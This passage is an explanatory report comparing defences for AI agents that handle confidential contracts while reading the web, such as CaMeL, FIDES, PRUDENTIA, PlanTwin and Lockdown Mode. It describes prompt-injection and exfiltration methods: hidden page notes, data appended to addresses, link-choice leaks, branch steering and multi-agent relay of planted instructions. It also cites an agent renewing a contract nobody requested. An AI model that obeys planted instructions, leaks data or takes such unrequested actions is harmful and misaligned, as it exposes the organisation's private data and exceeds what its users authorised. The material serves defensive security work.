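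PrivScope edits the request before it leaves the device. It keeps names, contact details, account numbers and payment details in a local table, because a search for clinics doesn't need them. The local model then judges whether the cloud step needs each remaining fact. PrivScope sends facts from earlier tasks only if the current request explicitly depends on them, and it never sends facts it can't trace to a source.

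PrivScope then makes the remaining facts less specific. An exact address can become a neighbourhood, a city or a region, and "tooth pain" can become "dental concern" or "health concern". Its developers choose the level of detail in advance by testing sample tasks, starting with the vaguest wording and adding detail until the results are usable. After the cloud model returns a list of clinics, the device ranks them using the exact address and diary.

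Seeam and colleagues tested this on 100 synthetic requests for medical appointments. The success rates below are for two of the three cloud models.

| Measure | Unedited request (%) | Presidio redaction (%) | PrivScope (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks that reveal at least one sensitive fact | 96 | 94 | 88 |
| Sensitive facts revealed per task, on average | 81.2 | 58.2 | 56.0 |
| Private values an attacking model recovers | 64.3 | 29.3 | 23.1 |
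| Tasks with a usable answer, GPT-4o-mini | 87 | 73 | 82 |
| Tasks with a usable answer, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 89 | 63 | 84 |

PrivScope also cut leakage from the stored user profile from 17.7 per cent in unedited requests to zero. But 88 per cent of tasks still revealed something sensitive, because the requests themselves contained sensitive facts and PrivScope lets a fact through when it classifies it as necessary for the search. The list of sensitive facts includes both a possible sexually transmitted disease and the need to catch a bus after six, so this percentage is a poor measure of how much harm the disclosures could do.

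PrivScope and Presidio revealed nearly the same share of facts, so PrivScope's advantage is mainly that the answers remain useful. Few tasks succeeded under any method with the third cloud model, Claude Haiku 4.5, because the model often gave general advice when the user wanted the names of clinics.

For the pump housings, a request trimmed this way could be for the price of cast aluminium housings in orders above 250,000 units. The price page uses that threshold, so the exact volume would be unnecessary. The contract price and Brennick's name would stay on the manufacturer's machines.

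PrivScope took about three seconds to edit a request on a laptop with 16 gigabytes of memory, while Presidio took 0.04 seconds. PrivScope has only been tested on one kind of task, finding a provider, where a vague question usually still gets a useful list.

### Running the planner in-house

Running the planner on the manufacturer's own machines would remove the need to edit what it sees. Local models plan worse, and how much worse depends heavily on their size.

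Models that fit on a laptop lag well behind cloud models. In the tests by Yuan and colleagues, Qwen3-4B, working alone with nothing hidden from it, completed 49.3 per cent of the airline tasks, 37.7 per cent of the retail tasks and 5.0 per cent of the GAIA questions. Gemini 3 Flash completed 88.7, 59.6 and 48.3 per cent, respectively.

PlanTwin's figure of 0.567 for the best local planner is weaker evidence. Yu and colleagues tried six local models, none with more than nine billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up a model). The best, Gemma-3-1B, was one of the smallest. Three others failed to produce usable plans and fell back on the same default. Hand-written keyword rules, with no language model choosing the steps, outscored all six at 0.653. The comparison shows that very small models struggled with PlanTwin's format, but not how well a company could plan on a good server.

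The same experiment provides better evidence on that point, because it found no clear gap between downloadable and closed models on its tasks. With full context, the downloadable models Kimi K2.5, GLM 5 and MiniMax M2.5 scored 0.843, 0.834 and 0.802, and the closed model, Gemini 3 Flash, scored 0.832. Yu and colleagues used the downloadable models through a cloud service. Gemini 3 Flash is a fast, cheaper model and not the strongest closed planner a company can rent, so a gap could still appear on harder work.

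Hardware is the larger obstacle. The Kimi K2 family has about a trillion parameters and uses only 32 billion of them for any one token, but the machine normally has to keep them all in memory. Even at half a byte each, a common form of compression, they take up roughly 500 gigabytes, not counting memory for the context. Qwen3-4B, compressed to about the same degree, needed 7.5 gigabytes on the Apple computer that Yuan and colleagues used. A planner like Kimi therefore needs a server with several data-centre chips. A large manufacturer could buy one, but a small firm would probably have to rent it, which would again put the planner on an outside host. Renting from a company that already stores the firm's files, or on confidential-computing hardware, would limit the extra exposure.

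Models also run slowly on modest machines. In PlanTwin's tests, the nine-billion-parameter model typically took 160 seconds per task on local hardware, while GLM 5 took 28 seconds in the cloud with full context.

### When the task needs the text

Everything short of local planning depends on the planner not having to read closely. Suppose the purchasing manager asks whether the company can leave the Brennick contract early, and the answer depends on this invented clause:

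> The buyer may terminate on ninety days' notice if the market price of aluminium falls by more than 15 per cent, unless the buyer has waived price review under clause 9.

Redaction would remove almost nothing from the clause, so the model company would receive nearly all of it. Typed placeholders might hide the ninety days and the 15 per cent. The planner could still follow the logic and have the device compare the fall in the aluminium price with PERCENT_1. But it would also receive the rest of the wording, which a confidentiality clause may cover.

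PlanTwin would withhold the wording, so the planner couldn't interpret it. The planner could only request an operation such as "extract constraints", and a local model or a person would have to notice that everything depends on clause 9. PrivScope would force a choice between privacy and a useful answer, because a clause vague enough to be safe, such as "a price-related right to terminate", no longer answers the question.

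PlanTwin's test doesn't detect this weakness because it doesn't measure how well a planner judges a contract. In document review, Kimi scored 0.77 with the full documents and 0.80 without any of their text. A planner can choose "extract constraints" and "compare" for almost any contract without knowing what is in it.

A workable compromise is to hide text by default and release it in small pieces. Once the manager approves, the gatekeeper could send the planner the termination clause and clause 9 but withhold the price schedule and the supplier's name. This keeps most of the contract from the model company, but someone has to know which clauses matter before the planner has read them. If the manager misses clause 9, the planner may give a confident wrong answer.

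### Protection against malicious pages

All of these designs are meant to guard against the planner's host, and a hostile web page is a different threat. Seeam and colleagues exclude prompt injection from the threats PrivScope is meant to stop, and running the planner locally doesn't stop it either.

Redaction helps a little if it also covers tool results and the application never restores the redacted values. A misled planner can't send an attacker a price it never received, though it can still send whatever the redaction missed.

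Placeholders offer limited protection because the device puts the real values back. If the hidden note on the supplier's page caused the planner to open an address ending in CONTRACT_PRICE_1, PAAC's device would, by design, replace the placeholder with 4.20 before making the request. The supplier would then receive the price, even though the planner never received it.

Yuan and colleagues tested PAAC against malicious tool results that tried to make the local model reveal private values to the cloud model. At most 0.2 per cent of such values leaked as a result. Attackers who knew the local model's instructions got past its first check in about five out of six attempts on one benchmark. The table of hidden values still worked, because ordinary software does the substitution and a misled model can't remove entries from the table. The researchers used arithmetic problems, family puzzles and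 general-knowledge questions, and did not test whether a page could make the planner misuse a tool.

PlanTwin offers the most protection of the group. Its local software reads the page and sends only a standard form to the cloud planner, so the planner never receives the page's instructions as text. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that a page might still cause the local model to fill in the form wrongly. They check the model's answers against fixed rules and send doubtful cases for review.

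Even if the planner were misled, it could request only the operations on the menu. If none of them let it open an address it chooses, the supplier's note could not cause the prices to leak. That part of the protection comes from restricting what the planner can do, and it would work just as well if the planner saw every document in full.

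## Limiting what a planner can do after reading the web

A hidden note on a supplier's price page can do damage only if the planner is able to carry out its instructions. An organisation can therefore assume that some page will eventually mislead the planner, and limit which records the planner's tools can open, where it can send requests, and what text can influence its next step.

Some of these limits hold whatever the model does. If the page reader refuses every address outside a fixed list, no text on a web page can make it open another one. Filters, such as training a model to ignore planted instructions or having a second model look for attacks, usually work but can fail. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* cites a 2025 study in which attackers beat a combination of two training methods every time, and twelve other filters about as easily. Limits that don't depend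 on the model have a different weakness, since they cover only what someone thought to include in the rules.

### Access for a single task

The purchasing assistant could open the other housing contracts because it used the manager's full access. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), a guide for security managers, recommends issuing access for each task instead. When the manager asks a question, the application creates a token, a digital pass that records who started the task and what it is for. The application then exchanges this token for narrower ones, each valid for a short time, on one system and for one kind of action. The tokens stay outside the planner's context, so a misled planner can't copy one into a web address.

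For the Brennick question, the contract store would accept a pass only for the Brennick contract, and the ledger would accept one for Brennick's payments over the last twelve months. Like narrowly granted capabilities, these passes would protect the other housing contracts but not the Brennick price.

OpenAI also describes an agent that processes invoices and notices that a subscription to document-signing software is about to lapse. The agent tries to renew it so that it can keep working. The vendor and amount may be within the payment system's limits, but renewal commits the company to a contract, which nobody asked the agent to do. A pass for paying approved invoices would not cover the renewal, so the agent would have to request a new pass.

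Narrow access limits what the planner's host can receive, because a planner that searches too widely gets nothing back. Narrow access does not affect legitimate web queries. For example, the words "large orders" come from the one contract the planner is supposed to read.

### Asking the user

Many assistants require confirmation before they take consequential actions. GitHub Copilot Chat in Visual Studio Code, for example, runs read-only tools automatically but requires approval for the rest. This rule would not protect the manufacturer, because the purchasing assistant's tools are all read-only. Confirmation has to cover requests that leave the organisation as well as changes to data.

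Requiring human approval can mean frequent interruptions. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* counted the approvals that an ordinary agent would need on WASP, a set of browser tasks on simulated GitLab and Reddit sites. Each task was only to post a comment or upvote a post, yet it took about three approvals on GitLab and one to two on Reddit. People who face such prompts all day may start to approve them without reading, a problem known as confirmation fatigue. The experiments did not measure how often this happens, because they assumed that a person would reject every malicious request.

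The wording of the approval question also matters. During a price search, "Open a page on a supplier's website?" looks routine. OpenAI recommends showing the reviewer the proposed effect, the affected resource and the destination. A question such as "Send the prices from three housing contracts to this supplier?" would be much harder to approve by accident. Ordinary software has to write the question, because a misled planner could describe its own request in reassuring terms.

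Confirmation usually comes too late to limit what the planner's host receives. As OpenAI notes, approving or refusing an outgoing message does not undo the reading of sensitive records. Confirmation could catch a query that unintentionally reveals too much if the manager reviews each query before it goes out, but few managers would refuse one like "cast aluminium pump housing unit price large orders".

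### Closing the exits

The application can also restrict the routes by which data leaves, most simply with a list of allowed destinations. The manufacturer might let the page reader open only two commodity-price services and a trade association's website. The hostile supplier would then receive nothing, but the assistant would also miss genuine quotes from unlisted suppliers. A listed site can still pass requests on to other sites, as Bing did in the SearchLeak attack on Copilot.

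Restricting a planner to fixed links lets it use more of the web. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) suggests that a travel assistant should open only addresses returned by trusted sources, never ones it has constructed. Under this rule, the purchasing assistant could open any search result but could not add "4.20" to the end of an address.

Some information can still escape through the choice of link, as ZombieAgent showed with ChatGPT. Suppose the supplier controls 16 pages that the planner may open. Each choice can convey up to log₂ 16 = 4 bits. A price between 0.00 and 9.99 euros has 1,000 possible values, or about 10 bits, so three page visits could reveal it. A limit on the number of pages per task would have to be very low to protect even one price.

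Using stored copies of pages blocks this route because the website never receives a request. OpenAI introduced an optional ChatGPT setting based on this approach in February 2026.

#### Lockdown Mode

OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* describes Lockdown Mode, a setting offered to users at higher risk. It targets the last stage of a theft, when data leaves. With the setting on, ChatGPT can browse only cached pages and may not display images in ordinary answers, according to OpenAI's *Lockdown Mode*. The setting turns off deep research and agent mode, stops ChatGPT from downloading files for analysis, and prevents users from giving network access to code written in Canvas, ChatGPT's editing workspace.

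A cached copy of the price page could still contain the hidden note, and OpenAI says that injected text in a cached page or uploaded file can affect an answer's accuracy.

Lockdown Mode still leaves some ways for data to get out. In employer-managed workspaces, it does not automatically switch off connected apps, so administrators must decide which apps and actions to allow. OpenAI advises against actions that write data if the administrator cannot confirm who will see the result. A comment on a support ticket, for instance, might be visible to a customer. Lockdown Mode also does not change network access in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent.

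Blocking live browsing firmly limits one route for data theft, but OpenAI does not guarantee that the mode as a whole prevents theft. An administrator still has to check for remaining routes, such as the page-opening tool that stayed available in Rovo after search was turned off.

Lockdown Mode does not reduce what OpenAI receives as the planner's host or change whether OpenAI may use conversations to improve its models. Stored copies of web pages prevent websites from learning anything through page visits. But a legitimate search query still reaches a new party unless the planner's host also runs the search, as in the offline search that OpenAI sells to workplaces.

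### The Rule of Two

Meta starts from the combination of abilities an agent has. Until models can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, its rule allows an agent no more than two of these three properties in a session:

- **A:** it can process untrustworthy inputs.
- **B:** it can access sensitive systems or private data.
- **C:** it can change state or communicate externally.

An agent that needs all three properties must have a person's approval or another reliable check, rather than work autonomously. The rule draws on Willison's lethal trifecta, but the rule's third property also covers harmful changes that send no data out.

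The purchasing assistant has all three properties, and the manufacturer could remove any one of them.

| Property removed | What the assistant would do | What the manufacturer would lose |
|---|---|---|
| Untrustworthy inputs | Compare the contract with a vetted price service | Quotes from the open web |
| Private data | Search the web using only the manager's question | The comparison, which the manager would have to make |
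| External communication | Compare the contract with stored pages | Current prices |

An agent can also switch from one pair of properties to another during a session. In Meta's example, it starts with web access and no private data, then permanently loses the ability to communicate before it opens internal systems. The purchasing assistant would collect several price pages, lose its web tools and then read the contract. The hidden note would already be in its context, but the assistant could not send the prices out unless the application loaded images from its answer.

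This order also prevents honest leakage of the contract, because the planner reads it only after sending every query. The planner's host still receives the contract afterwards.

The main objection is that useful research agents need all three properties at once. The purchasing assistant gets better results if it can read the contract, search for prices at that order volume, and then search again. Many tasks in MosaicLeaks have this structure. Meta's example of a web research assistant has only limited access to private data beyond the user's first prompt, so it is a different product from one that studies a company's contracts.

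Meta concedes that some of the most wanted uses do not fit the rule, such as a background process that nobody is watching. The rule still permits these agents under supervision, but this means the most useful assistants rely on human approvals, with the problems of habitual approval. CaMeL and FIDES are designed to let one assistant have all three properties with less supervision.

### Separating the plan from the page

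Google DeepMind published CaMeL in 2025. It builds on Willison's earlier proposal to use two language models, one that plans and one that reads untrusted text. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, describe how it works:

1. The planner receives the user's request and the tool descriptions, and writes a complete program in a restricted form of Python.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and calls the tools. It stores each result in a variable that the planner never reads.
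3. When the program needs a fact from a document, the interpreter gives the text to a second, "quarantined" model. This model has no tools and can only return a value, such as a price.
4. The interpreter tags every value with its sources and permitted readers, and carries the tags over to anything computed from it.
5. Before each tool call, a policy written by the organisation checks the tool, its inputs and their tags, and allows or denies the call.

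For the purchasing question, the program might look like this:

```
contract = search_contracts("Brennick pump housing")
price = ask_model("What is the unit price?", contract)
results = search_web("pump housing unit price")
page = read_page(first_address(results))
market = ask_model("What price range is quoted?", page)
answer = compare(price, market)
```

The planner writes these lines before any tool has run, so it sees neither the contract nor the page. The hidden note reaches only the quarantined model. That model might return a false price range, but it cannot search for more contracts, and no line of the program runs such a search.

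*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) uses the term control-flow integrity to mean that only trusted information determines which sequences of actions are possible. This property holds no matter how easily the quarantined model is misled, but it doesn't guarantee that the answer is true.

#### Private data in CaMeL

The web query in this program cannot leak anything from the contract, because the planner wrote it without reading the contract. It is also a worse query, with no mention of cast aluminium or large orders. The planner could improve it by adding the contract's volume:

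```
volume = ask_model("How many units a year?", contract)
results = search_web("pump housing price " + volume)
```

The volume has the same permitted readers as the contract, and the search company is not one of them. A policy can therefore block the query or require the manager's approval before the figure is sent. CaMeL can stop this kind of accidental leak only if the organisation has written a policy for it.

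What a model's host receives depends on where the quarantined model runs. If the same model company runs both models, it receives the contract in one call and the manager's question in another. If the manufacturer runs the quarantined model on its own machines, the planner's host receives only the question, the tool descriptions and the program. PlanTwin similarly uses local software to read the documents. A small local model can probably find a unit price in a contract, but it may misread the clause about early termination.

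#### When the page decides the next step

Suppose the price page says that prices for large orders are in a separate catalogue for each alloy. An ordinary planner would read this, check the alloy in the contract and open the right catalogue. CaMeL's planner never sees the page, so it would have to write a branch for the catalogues in advance. Without that branch, the program would finish with the wrong prices or none.

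*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) compares plans for two benchmarks and shows how much the number of such branches can grow. AgentDojo has 97 tasks in simulated office, travel, banking and messaging systems, and CaMeL's plans for it averaged about 5 tool calls and 4 branches. OSWorld requires an agent to operate ordinary computer programs by looking at the screen. The paper's version of CaMeL produced plans for OSWorld that averaged 41 tool calls and 40 branches, and roughly half of the steps in a plan never ran.

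With these longer plans, the system kept at most 57 per cent of the performance of leading models on OSWorld. Some smaller open models improved by up to 19 per cent. So planning in advance can work on a changing screen, but a company that already uses a leading model would lose much of its performance.

Branches also allow what Foerster and colleagues call branch steering. In one of their attacks, an advertisement imitates a cookie notice. The program already has a branch for dismissing cookie notices, so it clicks on the advertisement and arrives at the attacker's site. Similarly, a supplier could falsely claim that bulk prices are in its catalogue, and the purchasing program would take its existing branch to the catalogue.

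The researchers considered two defences: checking the screen against the page's underlying code, and asking a second model to confirm what the first one saw. They built an attack to expose the weakness of each. Both defences are filters, without the firm guarantee that the plan they protect has.

#### CaMeL with several agents

Large assistants often divide work between agents, and a guarantee for each agent does not always cover the group. Peters-Gill and colleagues set up a main agent, a database agent and a notification agent, each protected by CaMeL. The user wanted a summary of job applicants sent to a colleague on Slack. The database contained a planted instruction to send the data to an outside email address.

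The first two agents kept to their plans. But the main agent then put the summary, including the planted instruction, into its message to the notification agent. The notification agent treated that message as a trusted request and wrote a program that also emailed the data to the attacker. A web agent could pass the supplier's note to a contract agent in the same way.

The researchers' extension, multi-CaMeL, sends instructions and data separately between agents. Its interpreter rejects any instruction that depends on a tool result. They tested it on a version of AgentDojo that divides each task among several agents, with 949 attack cases for each model and set-up.

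| Model | Attacks that succeeded, no CaMeL (%) | CaMeL in each agent (%) | Multi-CaMeL (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1 | 0.5 | 0.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6 | 0.4 | 0.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

GPT-5.5's training was enough for it to resist every attack in the benchmark without CaMeL. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn that this does not show the model is immune, because the benchmark uses a fixed set of attacks. In larger tests, attackers who adapted their methods have succeeded against every leading model tested.

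Agents still complete fewer tasks with CaMeL, though the loss is shrinking. On a separate benchmark of 112 professional tasks, putting CaMeL in each agent lowered the success rate by 21.6 percentage points on average, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models, Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. Multi-CaMeL lowered it by a further 3.2 points on average and 0.85 points for those two models. The researchers also had to describe the format of every tool's output, because the planner never sees the results and must know their format to write code for them. The manufacturer would have to do the same for its contract store and ledger.

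#### Checking the program before it runs

CaMeL checks each call when the program reaches it. By then, earlier calls may already have opened private documents and used time and tokens. CaMeLoT, a system built by Nikolaou and colleagues, examines the program before it runs. It turns the program into a map of every path it could take, and a standard verification tool checks the map against the organisation's rules. If a path breaks a rule, the planner receives a description of that path and tries to repair the program.

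For example, the manufacturer could require all web searches to come before the contract search. In the notation that CaMeLoT uses, the rule would be roughly

AG(call_search_web ⇒ ¬called_search_contracts)

AG means "at every point on every path". The program above breaks this rule because it opens the contract first, so CaMeLoT would reject it before the contract left the store. The planner could fix the program by moving two lines.

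Rules that depend on actual values or lists of permitted readers can still be checked only when the program runs. CaMeLoT also simplifies loops, so it can reject some safe programs. According to *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025), a more basic problem is that some features of Python, such as errors that change which code runs next, make strong guarantees about information flow hard to establish. The paper recommends a simpler language designed for security.

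### Labels that decide each call

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025) introduced Microsoft's FIDES, which lets the planner choose each step as it goes. Every item of data has two labels. One lists who may read it, as in Denning's lattice model. The other marks it as trusted or untrusted, and anything computed from both trusted and untrusted data is marked untrusted.

The context also has labels. If a tool result would make those labels stricter, FIDES puts the result in a variable and shows the planner only the variable's name. The planner can pass the variable to another tool without reading it, or ask a quarantined model a question about it. It can also open the variable, but the context then takes on the stricter labels for the rest of the task.

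FIDES can limit the quarantined model's answer to yes or no, or to a choice from a list. A yes-or-no answer carries one bit, which is too little to contain an instruction, so a policy may let the planner read it and still treat the planner's next decision as trusted. For example, the planner could query the quarantined model about whether the price page refers to a separate catalogue, then decide what to do. If the planner needs the page's full text to decide, it has to open the variable.

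Before a tool runs, the software can apply two rules:

- **Trusted action:** the planner may make the call only if no untrusted text influenced the decision.
- **Permitted flow:** data may go out only if every recipient may read it.

Suppose the planner opens the variable that contains the hostile price page. The context becomes untrusted, and the note leads the planner to look up the other housing contracts. FIDES can allow this because reading internal data sends nothing out. The planner then tries to open the supplier's web address with three contract prices appended. This call fails the first rule because the context is untrusted, and the second because the supplier is not allowed to read the contracts. The software blocks the call or asks the manager, even if the model fails to detect the attack.

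#### The gap for honest queries

Microsoft's later version of these policies allows a tool to send data out if the call meets either rule. A planner that has read the contract but no web page could therefore search for "300,000 pump housings at 4.20 euros", as long as the manufacturer labels its contracts as trusted. The policy treats this disclosure as intentional because nobody outside has influenced the decision. The MosaicLeaks results suggest that this assumption is often wrong, since planners disclosed private facts without being asked.

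Applying the permitted-flow rule to every query would close the gap, but it would again block a search for tomorrow's weather. A better option is to hide the contract in a variable, so that the planner writes its query without reading the contract. FIDES can do this, but in its AgentDojo tests it hid only untrusted data, not confidential data.

FIDES also assumes that no adversary can see the text sent to the model, so its rules do not treat the planner's host as a recipient. Hiding the contract from the planner would reduce what that host receives only if the quarantined model ran on a different host.

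Even when the rules work, they control direct flows of data but not implicit ones, such as what an observer can infer from whether a planner searches at all. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026), a computer-checked analysis of CaMeL-style tags, shows that an attacker who sees a refused request and its inputs can learn about private notes, while seeing only which tool the system refused is harmless. A company that sends records of blocked calls to an outside monitoring service should therefore leave out the inputs.

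#### Results on AgentDojo

The table shows FIDES's 2025 results with GPT-4o. The first four columns of figures give the percentage of tasks completed without an attack, and the last gives the number of successful attacks after Microsoft removed cases that the benchmark had scored incorrectly.

| Agent | Office | Travel | Banking | Slack | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, no rules | 75.0 | 70.0 | 98.8 | 93.3 | 152 |
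| Ordinary agent with rules | 37.0 | 73.0 | 37.5 | 20.0 | 0 |
| FIDES, no rules | 63.5 | 50.0 | 65.0 | 63.8 | 21 |
| FIDES with rules | 59.0 | 41.0 | 52.5 | 47.6 | 0 |

The rules stopped every attack, even on the ordinary agent. FIDES's variables and quarantined model mainly let the agent complete some of the tasks that the rules had blocked. Weighted by the number of tasks in each setting, completion was about 82 per cent for the ordinary agent, 41 per cent for the same agent with rules, and 52 per cent for FIDES with rules. The 30-point drop from the ordinary agent to FIDES with rules matches the largest loss that *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* reports for FIDES and CaMeL on this benchmark.

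Many of the failures in banking were deliberate, because those tasks require the agent to follow instructions in a file, which the rules forbid when the file is untrusted. The right actions depend on what the agent reads in over 40 per cent of the banking and Slack tasks, compared with 5 per cent of the office tasks.

FIDES did better with a stronger model. With OpenAI's o1, it completed 16 per cent more tasks than an ordinary agent under the same rules. Each question to the quarantined model adds delay and uses more tokens, but Microsoft did not report how much of either.

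#### When a person has to release data

If a call breaks the rules, somebody has to approve it or the task stops. PRUDENTIA, Microsoft's 2026 successor to FIDES, is designed to make this rarer by giving the planner the labels and rules, so that it can look for a plan that complies. PRUDENTIA can also ask the user to endorse a piece of untrusted data, which relabels the data as trusted. If an email contains ten tasks, the user can endorse the email once instead of approving ten actions.

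On AgentDojo with OpenAI's o4-mini, PRUDENTIA completed 73.2 per cent of tasks and needed 19.2 approvals across all those it completed, while FIDES completed 75.7 per cent and needed 36.8 approvals. With o3-mini and no approvals, PRUDENTIA completed 59.1 per cent of tasks, FIDES 50.1 per cent, and an ordinary agent 24.3 per cent.

Asking fewer questions should make the manager less likely to approve out of habit, but a mistaken endorsement can do more harm. If the manager endorsed the supplier's price page, the planner would treat the note in white text as trusted, along with the prices. The application would at least have to show the manager the page's full text, including the hidden parts.

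PRUDENTIA has no equivalent button for making private data public. Its developers argue that this decision depends too much on the situation, so the user has to approve each disclosure separately. The purchasing assistant's user would judge whether a particular query can go to a particular recipient, rather than declare the whole contract safe to share.

#### Label enforcement in products

Microsoft has started to put these ideas into products. Its *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (May 2026) announced FIDES as an experimental part of Agent Framework, Microsoft's toolkit for building agents. By default, the toolkit hides untrusted results from the main model and sends questions about them to a quarantined model. In the example code, the quarantined model also runs in the cloud, so this default protects against hostile text but doesn't keep data from the company hosting the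 model.

Microsoft's *Information-flow control* describes experimental support for the technique in GitHub Copilot's command-line tool. The support so far covers only selected tools from GitHub's own server. In one example, which involves no attacker, Alex asks an assistant to answer some emails. Priya has sent Alex a preview of the quarterly sales, and Marco, who is not allowed to see the figures yet, has written to ask about them. After the assistant has read both emails, only Alex may read a reply based on them, so the software will not send one to Marco without asking.

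The same article suggests a rule that tools that read from the open web can be called only with public inputs. This would stop the purchasing assistant from putting contract details in a search unless the manager approved the query.

All of this depends on correct labels. GitHub's server labels everything from a private repository as trusted, although outsiders may have written some of it. Agent Framework treats data from an unlabelled tool as both trusted and public. So if the manufacturer forgot to label its page reader, the supplier's note would count as trusted. If it forgot to label its contract store, the rules would let the contract prices go to anyone.
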